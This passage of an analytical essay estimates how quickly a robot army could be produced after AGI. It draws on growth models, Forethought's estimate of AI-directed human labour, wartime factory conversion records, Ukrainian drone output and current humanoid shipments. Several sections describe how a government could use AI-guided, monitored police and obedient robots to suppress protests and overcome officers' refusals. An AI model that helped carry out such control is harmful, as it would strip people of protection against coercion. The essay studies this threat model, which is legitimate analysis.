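An engineer who had made a cruder calculation replied that the doubling time could be about five weeks if the machines and their products were five times smaller. He argued that most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. This might speed up production of small drones, but a robot that carries ammunition or restrains a person has to be fairly large.

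Fixed proportions can also hide shortages. A model with 71 industries, or even 398, treats each industry as able to expand smoothly, even though a single product within it might be much harder to scale up. A reader suggested that advanced chips could be the bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling, because they have long lead times and a very complex supply chain. Binder thinks this is unlikely, but he acknowledged that the model might not show a chip shortage because chips are grouped into a larger industry. It could miss shortages of particular robot parts for the same reason.

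### What economists expect

Many economists expect much slower growth than Binder's yearly doubling, which is growth of 100% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4–5% is a more reasonable expectation. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. That doesn't quite fit Moll and Imas, who expect AI's abilities to grow explosively but think the economy will respond after long delays.

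Moll and Imas forecast GDP in a given period, while Binder calculates how much machinery an automated economy could physically make. He doesn't convert his results to GDP because goods would become so cheap that their total value could grow much more slowly than their number.

Slow GDP growth wouldn't rule out a robot army either. At $30,000 each, 1.3 million robots would cost $39 billion, about 0.13% of America's yearly GDP. Even at ten times the price, the country could pay for them over a few years without unusual growth. If Moll and Imas are right, the economy as a whole would probably have fewer robots, but a determined government might still get its army. The delays they expect would be a bigger obstacle if those delays also affected robot factories.

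Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on a discussion forum, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems mostly right. The tables can show that an economy is physically able to double in a year. Binder argues that countries would let this happen because any country that refused would fall behind one that didn't, but this is a political argument that can't be tested with the tables.

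### Tasks that resist automation

Some work may remain difficult for machines long after AGI, but Binder argues that people whose jobs disappeared could do it. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran out of workers. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings. The limit is much lower if more tasks can't be automated. If one task in five still needed people, production could grow fivefold, or a little over two doublings, and if half did, it could only double. The argument also assumes that people can move into the remaining jobs quickly. Unemployed accountants wouldn't help much in the first year if those jobs required ten years' experience making precision tools.

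Economists have studied this problem in more general models. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Every task is essential, so the tasks that still need people limit total output, however productive machines become at the others. Growiec, in *Automation, Partial and Full*, also finds that human work remains a bottleneck under partial automation, and that the bottleneck disappears once machines can do the whole job. Both results are compatible with Binder's twentyfold figure, which describes how far production could grow before it reached that limit. They conflict with it only if machines remain unable to do the last tasks for a long time.

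Even if the economy could grow only fivefold, it would probably be large enough to support a robot army. Tasks that still require people matter more within the army. If machines did 19 of every 20 tasks in a force of 1.3 million, it would still need about 65,000 people, so it would not be fully automated.

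## People working under AI direction before robots take over

People can already do the physical tasks that are hardest for robots, and AGI would free many people from other jobs. Some forecasters therefore expect a stage after AGI in which people do most of the physical work while AI plans it and gives them detailed instructions in real time through phones or smart glasses. Forethought calls this *AI-directed human labour* and expects it to come before fully autonomous factories, because directing people this way requires better AI but not better robots.

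In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that a company with superintelligence could pay millions of people to work on its building sites and in its factories, and coach even those who knew nothing about construction through every step. He called such a worker a "moist robot". In *AI 2027*, workers need this help because the AI's factory designs are generations ahead of anything people have built.

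This stage would end, at the latest, when AI no longer needed people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient" AI, which has enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing without any human labour. An army could stop needing human soldiers long before that, while people still mined the ore and repaired the machines.

### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

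Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies three gains and rounds the answer down from 12.

| Source of the gain | Forethought's figure | Range from the studies it cites |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2x | 1.6–1.9x |
| Better-run firms | 3x | 1.7–3.7x |
| More manual workers | 2x | No study cited |
| All three together | 12x | 5.4–14x, if the number of manual workers doubles |

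The figure for workers comes from two studies of how much output varies between people. In one, which covered mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the average. The other study gives 1.9 times.

Forethought places a worker three standard deviations above average at the 99.97th percentile, but the correct figure is the 99.87th, or about one worker in 740. The error barely affects the estimate. The standard is still demanding, because AI would have to make the average worker as good as the best of several hundred. If AI made the average worker only as good as the best of six, the gain would be 1.2 to 1.3 times.

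Forethought draws on three papers that measure how much productivity varies between firms. An improvement of two standard deviations would multiply a firm's productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. Forethought doesn't assume three standard deviations for firms because AI could improve planning quickly but would take longer to improve physical equipment.

The last doubling assumes that many people who lose office jobs move into manual work. A reader of the note doubted this, because manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, and many people might prefer unemployment benefits. The assumption is more plausible in rich countries, which have more office workers. A government that mainly wanted robots could also double the workforce in only a few industries. If the number of manual workers didn't change, the range from the studies would be 2.7 to 7 times.

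The gains also multiply fully only if machines and materials increase in proportion to labour. If labour is about half the cost of production, as in Forethought's factory calculation, output in a standard economic model grows with the square root of labour. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, would then double output instead of quadrupling it, and the total gain would be sixfold. Firms could avoid some of this loss by using the extra workers to run existing machines at night.

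Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* estimates the tasks involved in the jobs that an economy would need if it mostly built more industry. About a third of the labour requires movement and dexterity. Another 6% is operating machines such as cranes, and 8% is reading instruments or inspecting things. The rest is work that a remote worker could do or that an automated economy wouldn't need.

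If AI took over everything except the hands-on third of the work, and all the workers moved to that third, they could do three times as much hands-on work. If coaching also made each person 1.6 to 1.9 times as productive, they could do about five or six times as much. This estimate leaves out any benefit from better planning, but it assumes that workers such as purchasing clerks can learn trades such as pipefitting. A range of three to ten times seems reasonable, though the top end would require almost everything to go well.

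### Are the best workers much better than average?

David Manheim, a policy researcher, objected that the estimate for workers depends on productivity following a bell curve. If productivity instead has a fat tail, with a few people many times better than the rest, then AI that brought everyone up to the top level would raise output much more than Forethought expects. He added that many measures of productivity can't show a fat tail because of the kind of performance they record.

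Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that studies usually find something close to a bell curve, even when they measure output objectively. Clear exceptions come mostly from elite knowledge work. He agreed that studies might miss some differences, such as a worker's effect on team morale.

One study that Forethought cites in a different calculation supports Manheim. It measured performance in dollars and found that workers one standard deviation above the median were worth twice as much as the median worker. Workers two standard deviations above were worth seven times as much, and those three above were worth 25 times as much. Using 25 instead of 2 in the table would raise the gain from twelvefold to 150-fold.

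That seems far too high for manual work, since a bricklayer can't lay 25 times as many bricks as a competent colleague. He might be worth 25 times as much on the day he notices that the foundations are in the wrong place, and AI could give every worker this kind of judgement. But avoiding expensive mistakes is also part of running a firm well, so the threefold figure for firms may already include much of this gain. Manheim's objection is a good reason to doubt the upper limit, but it only weakly supports expecting a gain far above tenfold.

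### What instruction can't supply

The figure for firms may be too high, because one firm can look three times as productive as another if it has newer machines, a popular product or a site beside a port. AI could help the weaker firm schedule its work, but couldn't give it a better location. Forethought's cutoff of two standard deviations allows for some of this, but Forethought doesn't separate management from the other causes, so the right allowance could be much larger.

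As an extreme example, a reader suggested that the most productive manual workers, such as surgeons in rich countries, may produce more than a thousand times as much value as farmhands in poor ones, and that a phone and good instructions would close very little of that gap. The reader still thought a company could do very well by employing low-skilled workers in a country such as India and having AI train and direct them. If so, AI direction might help poorer countries most, provided they could also get the machines and electricity.

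Workers also know things that aren't in any manual. Another reader gave the example of a machine that works only if someone tightens a particular screw first. AI would have to learn thousands of such details in each factory before it could give good instructions. Cameras worn by workers would help it learn, and a new factory would have fewer old habits to discover. But the first months in an existing factory might be slow, and some firms would refuse to send recordings of their trade secrets to an outside AI company.

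The studies behind Forethought's table measure differences among people and among firms, but none tested whether AI instruction can close those gaps. A direct test would give AI instruction to randomly chosen work crews and compare their output and mistakes with those of other crews.

Measured output is better evidence than workers' opinions. In a 2025 METR trial, as Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, experienced programmers working on large, established codebases were slower with AI tools but believed they were faster. Most had little practice with the tools, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the result is weak evidence of what AGI could do. But a factory manager who reports that AI guidance has doubled output could be making the same mistake.

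### The effect on the lag

AI-directed labour could shorten the lag most at the beginning, when people have to build and convert the factories that make the first robots. At 100,000 robots a year, matching the size of America's active-duty force would take thirteen years. If AI direction tripled output, it would take a little over four years, and a tenfold rise would cut it to about sixteen months. Both reductions assume that suppliers can increase the output of parts by the same factor.

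The gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Higher output also doesn't make each project faster by the same factor. Ten times as many well-organised builders could build ten factories at once, but they couldn't finish one factory in a tenth of the time. Forethought's gains for workers and firms multiply to six, but it cuts doubling time by a factor of only two to four because new factories are hard to build quickly. The fivefold speed-up that *AI 2027* assumes for factory conversion is a little above that range.

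With human workers, production could also begin before robots can do everything. Binder guesses in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* that machines would fail at a few percent of the necessary tasks if industry had to automate today. The hardest tasks include fitting connectors by touch inside cramped equipment. He expects people to do such work during a build-up of several years.

The human and robot stages can therefore overlap. One reader of Forethought's note thought the human stage was hardly worthwhile because AI could take over an old factory and adapt existing drones to do most of the work. That might be true of a few sites, but there are far more people than capable robots, and many people already own a phone with a camera.

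Cheap human labour could also delay robots. Forethought estimates that a robot would replace six people, but if AI direction doubled each worker's output, it would replace only three. Employers would then have less reason to buy one, especially if former office workers pushed down wages for physical work, though Forethought is unsure whether those wages would rise or fall. A government that wanted robots for their obedience would still have a reason to buy them, but might have to pay for more of the factories itself.

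### Soldiers and police who take instructions from AI

Forethought and *AI 2027* describe AI directing builders and factory workers. AI could use the same equipment to direct soldiers and police while robots were still scarce. It could search camera footage for a suspect, send the nearest patrol, and tell a new recruit how to make the arrest. A soldier who lost the connection could carry on alone, unlike a robot controlled from a data centre.

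The productivity studies measured ordinary jobs, so it is hard to say how much more effective AI direction would make a police force. If the effect were as large as Forethought expects from better workers and better-run firms combined, about 125,000 officers could do the work of America's 750,000, though every arrest would still depend on a person who could refuse to make it.

AI direction could also weaken officers' ability to refuse orders. Forethought suggests it might make workers more interchangeable. If a recruit could do adequate police work after a few days, a government could choose people for loyalty, worry less about experience, and replace officers who went on strike. Experienced officers now have some protection because training replacements takes much longer.

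Cameras that guide officers can also monitor them. A commander could learn within minutes that an officer had let a protester go, and AI could examine every recording for signs of disloyalty. Forethought acknowledges that higher productivity might come with less freedom, though it is writing about workers in general.

Monitoring would make it especially hard for officers to refuse together. Officers who oppose an order, like soldiers during a coup, need to find out whether their colleagues agree, and they may not dare to ask while wearing a microphone.

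But a government still needs someone to punish the people who refuse orders. An officer who disobeys alone can be arrested by his colleagues, but if most of a unit disobeys, the government needs another unit, which may refuse too. AI could identify everyone involved and still be unable to detain any of them. Robots would remove this problem if they reliably obeyed the government.

High pay would solve only part of the problem. In *AI 2027*, very large salaries and company shares attract workers to the industrial zones. A rich government could offer police the same, and many would probably accept longer hours and constant monitoring in return. But they might still refuse to shoot at a crowd that included their neighbours.

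A podcast summary from Forethought says authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in industrial growth, because they might find it easier to move people between jobs and make them wear cameras. But a government that has to force people to work needs more obedient police than one that can pay willing workers.

A ruler at this stage could give the first robots the jobs that human officers are most likely to refuse, and use people for everything else. Ten thousand armed robots might guard the capital and disperse protests there while people under AI direction handled routine patrols. The ruler might then be able to suppress opposition in the capital years before robots could replace police nationwide.

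## How fast factories have switched to weapons

*AI 2027* expects superintelligence to convert factories about five times faster than people did in the Second World War. Wartime conversion already appears very quick. The American government halted production of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942. By June, car makers had finished most of their conversion and were using about 66% of their machine tools for war work, according to "Expansion of Aircraft Production", a chapter of the official air force history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. If AI could convert the factories five times faster, it would take about a month.

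But preparations began well before February 1942, and many plants were still far from full output in June. British and French orders from 1938 onwards paid for new aircraft and engine factories and may have brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year. In October 1940, William Knudsen, a car executive working for the government, asked car makers to produce parts for 12,000 bombers. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the car industry already had a $4 billion munitions programme.

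Car makers had delivered little of this by then. Their munitions output in 1941 was worth a quarter as much as their output of cars and trucks, and more than half of those munitions were military vehicles and parts, which required little conversion. Packard used an empty plant for aircraft engines, and Ford, Buick and Studebaker built new plants for theirs. No company wanted to give up car sales unless its competitors did too. So the five months from February to June 1942 show how quickly the industry could move its tools to war work once the government had banned civilian car production and placed military orders.

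### How long each plant took

The official history gives average times for the plants that supplied the Army Air Forces. The last column shows those times if AI made everything five times faster.

| Project | Wartime average | One fifth of that |
|---|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant, to first acceptable aircraft | 18 months | 3.6 months |
| New aircraft assembly plant, to full operation | 31 months | 6.2 months |
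| Switching a working aircraft plant to another type | 28 months | 5.6 months |
| New aircraft engine plant | 23 months | 4.6 months |
| Converting a car engine plant to aircraft engines | About 23 months | 4.6 months |
| Expanding a plant already in production | 21 months | 4.2 months |

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the special economic zones take about half a year to reach a million robots a month. That fits the last column if work starts at nearly every plant in the first few weeks and the robots' design is already finished.

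Converting a car engine plant took about as long as building a new one, because the special machinery took as long to make as the building did. Other kinds of plant were usually faster to convert than to build. But robots need large numbers of precise motors and gears, so engine plants may be the best comparison. An existing car factory might therefore save less time than it seems.

The comparison does favour robots on size. The Air Corps thought car factories lacked the space and clearance to assemble large aircraft, and only Ford and one division of General Motors assembled complete planes on a large scale. A person-sized robot would fit easily on a car assembly line.

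Conversion was easiest when the new product resembled the old one. Ford built its last civilian V-8 car on 10 February 1942, and its workers moved on to jeeps, according to *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car Made for the Duration*, a page from The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. According to an account from San Jose State University, car makers built 2.6 million military trucks and more than 600,000 jeeps during the war, but only about 49,000 tanks. By the same account, they made three-quarters of US aircraft engines but a tenth of the warplanes. By the same logic, car makers could probably switch to self-driving military trucks well before they could make humanoid soldiers.

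### Willow Run

The best-known wartime factory was Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which made the B-24, a four-engine bomber. The plant was new, but Ford tried to build bombers there the way it built cars.

| Date | Event | Months after ground-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| December 1940 | Government asks Ford for 1,200 bombers | −4 |
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 0 |
| November 1941 | Production begins | 7 |
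| 15 May 1942 | First bomber leaves the line | 13 |
| September 1942 | Deliveries begin | 17 |
| March 1944 | One bomber every 63 minutes | 35 |
| August 1944 | Peak month in the official history, 428 bombers | 40 |

Assembly Magazine reports the request for bombers, and USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II* gives the ground-breaking date. Sherman dates the start of production to November 1941, and Swopes (2022) gives the date of the first finished bomber. The museum's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* gives the hourly rate.

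The museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* reports 453 planes in April 1944, more than the official history gives for August, its record month. The April figure may include kits that other companies assembled, since the museum's total for the whole war, 8,685, is almost exactly the official count of 6,791 complete bombers plus 1,893 kits.

The Willow Run bomber plant took about three years from ground-breaking to reach its highest production rates. Four-fifths of its complete bombers came in 1944 and 1945. From September 1942 to the end of 1943 it delivered about 1,300, an average of 82 a month, which was less than a fifth of its later peak. In September 1943 the Army's Materiel Command was so worried that it suggested the government take over the plant.

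*The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history, adds that Ford took longer than most other airframe makers to get into production and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. Ford knew more about mass production than any of them, but it had never made a bomber. A superintelligence might have learned the aircraft business faster, but it too would have started with excellent general knowledge and no experience of making bombers.

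If the work had taken a fifth of the time, the first bomber would have been built less than three months after ground-breaking, and production would have peaked after eight months. A scenario's date could therefore be five months earlier if it marks the first robots off the line rather than full production.

### Wartime doubling times

American aircraft production rose sharply between 1940 and 1944, but the growth rate depends on how output is measured. These doubling times for yearly production are calculated from the totals in *The Production Record*.

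| Measure | Growth, 1940–44 | Doubling time | One fifth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of military aircraft | 16-fold | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| Number of military engines | 16-fold | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| Total engine horsepower | 27-fold | 10 months | 2.0 months |
| Total airframe weight | 45-fold | 9 months | 1.7 months |

The total weight of planes grew faster than the number of planes because the planes became much larger. If an army wanted a fixed number of robots of one size, the growth in the number of planes would probably be the better guide.

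Even at five times the wartime growth rate, a tenfold rise in production would take six to eight months. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, robot production seems to rise about tenfold between February and June 2028. To match that, AI would have to make production grow about seven to ten times as fast as it did in wartime, or start by converting more of the car industry.

Much of the wartime growth came from hiring. Employment in aircraft manufacturing, including suppliers, rose from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. Assembly lines let companies use people with little training, but many soon left. In 1942 a company had to hire 2,100 workers to increase its workforce by 1,000.

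Those workers also became much more productive. Monthly output per employee rose from 21 pounds of airframe in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944, partly because of longer hours in the first year. A B-17 bomber from Boeing's Seattle plant took 35,400 hours of work in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. The wartime record already includes these gains, which people made without AI, so the fivefold speed-up would have to come on top of them.

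### Could better management have made it five times faster?

In March 1943, Charles E. Wilson, chairman of the government's Aircraft Production Board, said unsolved management problems were holding production back. The Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials. AI managers could have saved a great deal of time if Wilson was right, but they would still have had to wait for metal and machines if shortages were the cause.

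Good evidence supports Wilson's view. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later, and they couldn't train managers at that rate. By 1943 the country had more factory space and machine tools than it could use. In December 1942, four new bomber plants were running at 20% of capacity or less, though they had only just started production. Millions of competent AI managers would have helped with the shortage of managers.

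Factories were also short of machine tools and aluminium. A bomber plant in Omaha was due to have all its machine tools by January 1942 but had only half of them. That March, a War Department official said Ford could double its daily output of one type of engine if it could get the aluminium.

Poor management made some of these shortages worse, though, because companies hoarded aluminium and ordered it at the wrong time. In the second quarter of 1943 the government began allocating steel, copper and aluminium centrally, and after that summer aluminium shortages rarely limited aircraft production. Better ways of working the metal also helped. AI could probably have drawn up such an allocation plan in 1941 and saved many companies a long wait.

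A fivefold speed-up is possible only if no large part of the conversion stays slow. If making special machinery takes 40% of the conversion time and AI can only halve that, the machinery alone would take a fifth of the original schedule, leaving no time for anything else. A two- or threefold speed-up seems much easier to defend from the wartime record, because it could come mostly from better planning. For a fivefold speed-up, AI would also have to make machine-tool production several times faster.

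The plant averages leave out some delays caused by politics. In June 1940 Congress lowered the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33 of them. Congress changed the tax and profit rules in October, and the government eventually supplied 89% of the money for aircraft plants. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* would avoid such disputes. A government that had to bargain with robot makers could lose several months before work on any factory began.

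### Ukraine's drones and ground robots

Ukraine has expanded drone production even faster. Its defence ministry said in early 2025 that it had bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and that in 2025 it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera. Tripling in a year means doubling about every seven and a half months. This rate is rough because it compares purchases with a plan, and the 2025 figure covers only first-person-view drones.

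These drones are much simpler than a bomber or a humanoid. A small workshop can assemble one by hand from a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera and some electronics. Many of those parts come from China, whose factories already made them in huge numbers for civilian buyers, so Ukraine mostly had to expand assembly rather than the rest of the supply chain. A country could do the same with robots only if someone else already mass-produced the parts and was willing to sell them.

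Human pilots still guide most of the drones, although some drones can follow a target by themselves in the last seconds of an attack. The millions of drones made each year have changed how soldiers fight, but many soldiers are now needed to fly them. If AGI could run on the drone or keep a reliable connection to it, it could remove the need for pilots, and the existing factories would then be making autonomous weapons almost at once.

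Ground robots are closer than drones to what a robot army would need, but there are far fewer of them. Ukraine planned to field about 15,000 in 2025, mostly remote-controlled vehicles that carry supplies, evacuate the wounded or lay mines. If production started at 15,000 a year and doubled as fast as drone purchases, it would reach 1.3 million a year in about four years, roughly one for every active-duty member of the American military. Most of those machines would still be small vehicles that can't search a house or detain anyone.

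### What robot makers would lack

Like the United States in 1942, a government building robots after AGI could use existing plants and suppliers, put its orders ahead of civilian ones, and move workers out of less urgent industries.

A factory switching to robot soldiers might not have a finished design to build. Every aircraft that the Army Air Forces used in the war was in production or under development before Pearl Harbor, according to The Army Air Forces in World War II's *AAF Aircraft of World War II*. Taking a weapon from conception to battle rarely took less than three years and often took five or more. Ford had trouble at Willow Run even though another company had already designed the bomber. If AI also made design and testing five times faster, a new robot soldier would still take seven months to a year. Companies could do much of that work before AGI, but if they haven't, the time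 it takes must be added to the plant times in the table above.

Designs also keep changing once a weapon is in use. The Army Air Forces wanted both mass production and constant improvements, so factories made standard planes and special centres then modified them for desert, Arctic or anti-submarine use. At their peak, these centres employed more than 45,000 people. Robots would need fewer physical changes of this kind because an army could update their software overnight, but hardware faults such as a weak knee joint would still need physical fixes.

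Factories also have to make spare parts, which leaves them less capacity for complete machines. In the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was so short of parts that it used about a fifth of its new planes as a source of parts to repair others. Over the war, spare engines and propellers came to 65% of the number originally installed on its aircraft. Robots that walk, lift and fall over every day would wear out motors and joints too, so a factory that could make a million complete robots a month might supply an army with considerably fewer if it also had to make the spares.

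## How many robots are made now, and which parts are scarce

Humanoid makers build tens of thousands of robots a year, far fewer than the millions of vehicles a year that American car makers built before they switched to weapons. The number of robots a year that factories could make when a build-up begins is their *starting capacity*. It determines how many more times production would have to double.

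### Counting humanoids

Researchers disagree about how many humanoid robots companies ship. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 worldwide in 2025. Another firm, IDC (2026), counted more than 18,000. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted 16,000. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives a figure of only about 7,000, but it excludes robots under 140 cm tall and those meant for research or entertainment.

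Counts for the first half of 2026 differ just as much. *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) puts global shipments at more than 22,000 humanoid robots. *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's count of about 19,100, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000.

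| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics (full-size, professional use) | About 7,000 | |
| Omdia | Over 13,000 | |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | | About 19,100 |
| Chinese industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | | Over 30,000 |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. The two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, are Chinese. AgiBot shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, and Unitree says it shipped over 5,500. Some of AgiBot's machines have a human-looking torso on wheels, and Unitree objects to counting them, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

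Counterpoint's latest figures, the most useful for measuring growth, show more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The third quarter's pace is about 64,000 a year. At that rate, factories would need twenty years to make one humanoid for every active-duty member of the American military.

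But humanoid shipments in the third quarter were about 45% higher than in an average quarter of the first half, a rate that doubles shipments roughly every eight months. If that rate continued, the industry would reach a million humanoids a month in about five years, even without AGI. If shipments doubled every year instead, it would take seven and a half years.

### Targets, capacity and deliveries

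Company targets far exceed deliveries. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), an AgiBot executive expects the company to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. Counterpoint's figures imply that it had shipped about 14,300 by the end of September. To reach even 40,000, it would have to ship more than five times as many robots in the fourth quarter as in the third.

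AgiBot needed more than two years to produce its first 5,000 robots and only six months for the next 10,000, a rate of roughly 1,700 a month. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives a total of 20,000 in September, so the company was still producing robots at about the same rate. Another Chinese company, UBTech, accounted for more than half of the industry's growth in the third quarter, largely because of a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks, tours and exhibitions.

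Tesla's targets are much higher. In early 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, talked about building roughly 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year. By Omdia's count, Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer, although it may have kept others for its own use. In October 2026 the company began production at its Fremont factory in California, on a line with a planned capacity of a million robots a year. Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is more humanoids each week than were shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026.

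In *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an account of Tesla's October earnings call, 易 (2026) reports that Musk expects to deliver robots to other companies only around the end of 2027 and says people shouldn't expect large sales that year. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the one in shortest supply limits how many robots Tesla can finish. Tesla left the entry for Optimus capacity blank in its financial report.

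The Fremont line is also a modern example of factory conversion. Tesla built its last Model S and Model X cars there in early May 2026, and the first robots followed a little over five months later, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). If Musk meets his target, going from the last car to full robot production will take about 20 months, with modern software but without AGI. That is only slightly faster than the average of 23 months that car engine plants took to convert in the Second World War.

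Other plants are much smaller. According to news reports, one production line in Foshan, in southern China, can make 10,000 humanoids a year. Making a million robots a month would take 1,200 such lines.

Market analysts have made the opposite mistake and forecast too few robots. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast 38,000 shipments in 2030, but by Counterpoint's count the industry passed that number in the first nine months of 2026. In April 2026 IDC expected 510,000 shipments in 2030, and by the autumn it had raised its forecast to more than 750,000. Bank of America expects 1.2 million that year, so even the optimistic forecasts are for about 100,000 robots a month. However, these are forecasts of sales, and a government that wanted a robot army could have more built than customers would buy.

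AgiBot's supply-chain chief says the main obstacle is finding profitable uses for the robots, with manufacturing capacity a smaller problem. If he is right, existing factories could make more robots than they ship now, and AGI that made the robots useful could raise production within months, before anyone built a new plant. But AgiBot has an interest in telling customers it can deliver, and it also complained about the supply of chips and other core materials.

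### What the robots do now

Most current humanoids could not do a soldier's or a guard's job. By Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, about a third went into entertainment and performances, 27% into research and producing training data, and 19% into guiding or serving visitors. Another 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses, together about 3,900 robots.

IDC found that about 69% of shipments went to labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 84% a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. Both may be right, since commercial uses can include entertainment, such as robots dancing in shopping centres.

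Even the robots in factories are mostly still being tested. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) quotes the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, as saying that carmakers are testing single- or double-digit numbers in their plants. In one of AgiBot's better demonstrations, eight robots loaded and moved parts on a tablet production line around the clock for six days, placing them to within a millimetre. Setting up the first workstation took about four months, and each later one took a week or two. These results are encouraging for factories, which can copy a workstation many times, but they are weak evidence about whether robots could patrol or fight.

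The International Federation of Robotics says most humanoid applications are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. AGI could replace that operator if it mastered robot control, but it couldn't make the body bigger or stronger. Unitree's G1, the most widely shipped model, is only about 1.3 metres tall. CGTN (2026) reports that 1,300 of the humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size. Some other models have wheels, which make it harder for them to climb stairs or cross rubble.

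Tesla's first production robots won't do useful work straight away. They will go to an internal programme called Optimus Academy, where Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks and collect data. Musk says the company still has to improve the robots' AI, mechanical reliability and working life. AGI might solve the AI problem quickly, but engineers would still have to find out how long parts such as knees and fingers last.

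Probably almost no existing robots could join an army, so a useful estimate starts with the factories. The average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in early 2026, according to Koetsier. Binder assumes about the same price for a robot body, but his robot can do the work of about four people.

### Other kinds of robot

Industrial robots give a much higher starting capacity. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025 and now have 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The stock grew by 9% that year. At that rate, it would double in about eight years, longer than the six years Forethought reported. The federation expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, which is slow compared with the growth in humanoids.

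Companies also sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Four-legged robots sell in smaller numbers, though they are better suited to rough ground. The Chinese research firm GGII estimated that Unitree sold about 23,700 of them in 2024, around 70% of the world total. Armies have tested four-legged robots, which have no hands, for scouting.

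*AI 2027* includes machine tools and self-driving vehicles in its million robots a month, so humanoids alone are too narrow a starting point. Humanoids, industrial robots and professional service robots together total a little over 900,000 a year. Reaching 12 million a year from that total takes fewer than four doublings, compared with seven and a half from humanoids alone. At one doubling a year, starting from humanoids alone makes the date almost four years later.

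The world already makes more than 12 million robots a year if household machines count. Consumer sales reached 34.2 million in 2025, mostly of simple domestic robots. Factories can therefore make small machines with motors, sensors and batteries in large numbers. It is much harder to make that many joints that can lift a person's weight thousands of times a day without wearing out.

### Gears, screws and hands

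Building 12 million humanoids a year (a million a month) would use a much larger share of the world's output of some parts than of others. The quantities below are rough because designs differ and companies rarely publish full parts lists.

| Part | In one robot | For 12 million robots | Compared with supply now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision gear reducers | About 14 | 168 million | Nearly 50 times what new industrial robots use |
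| Roller screws | About 14 | 168 million | Many times current output |
| Small hand motors | 30–32 | 360–384 million | Over 180 times what humanoids could use now |
| Rare-earth magnets | 2–4 kg | 24,000–48,000 tonnes | 8–19% of world output |
| Batteries | 2.3 kWh | 28 GWh | Less than 3% of world output |
| Main computer chip | 1 | 12 million | Less than 1% of the largest chipmaker's wafers |

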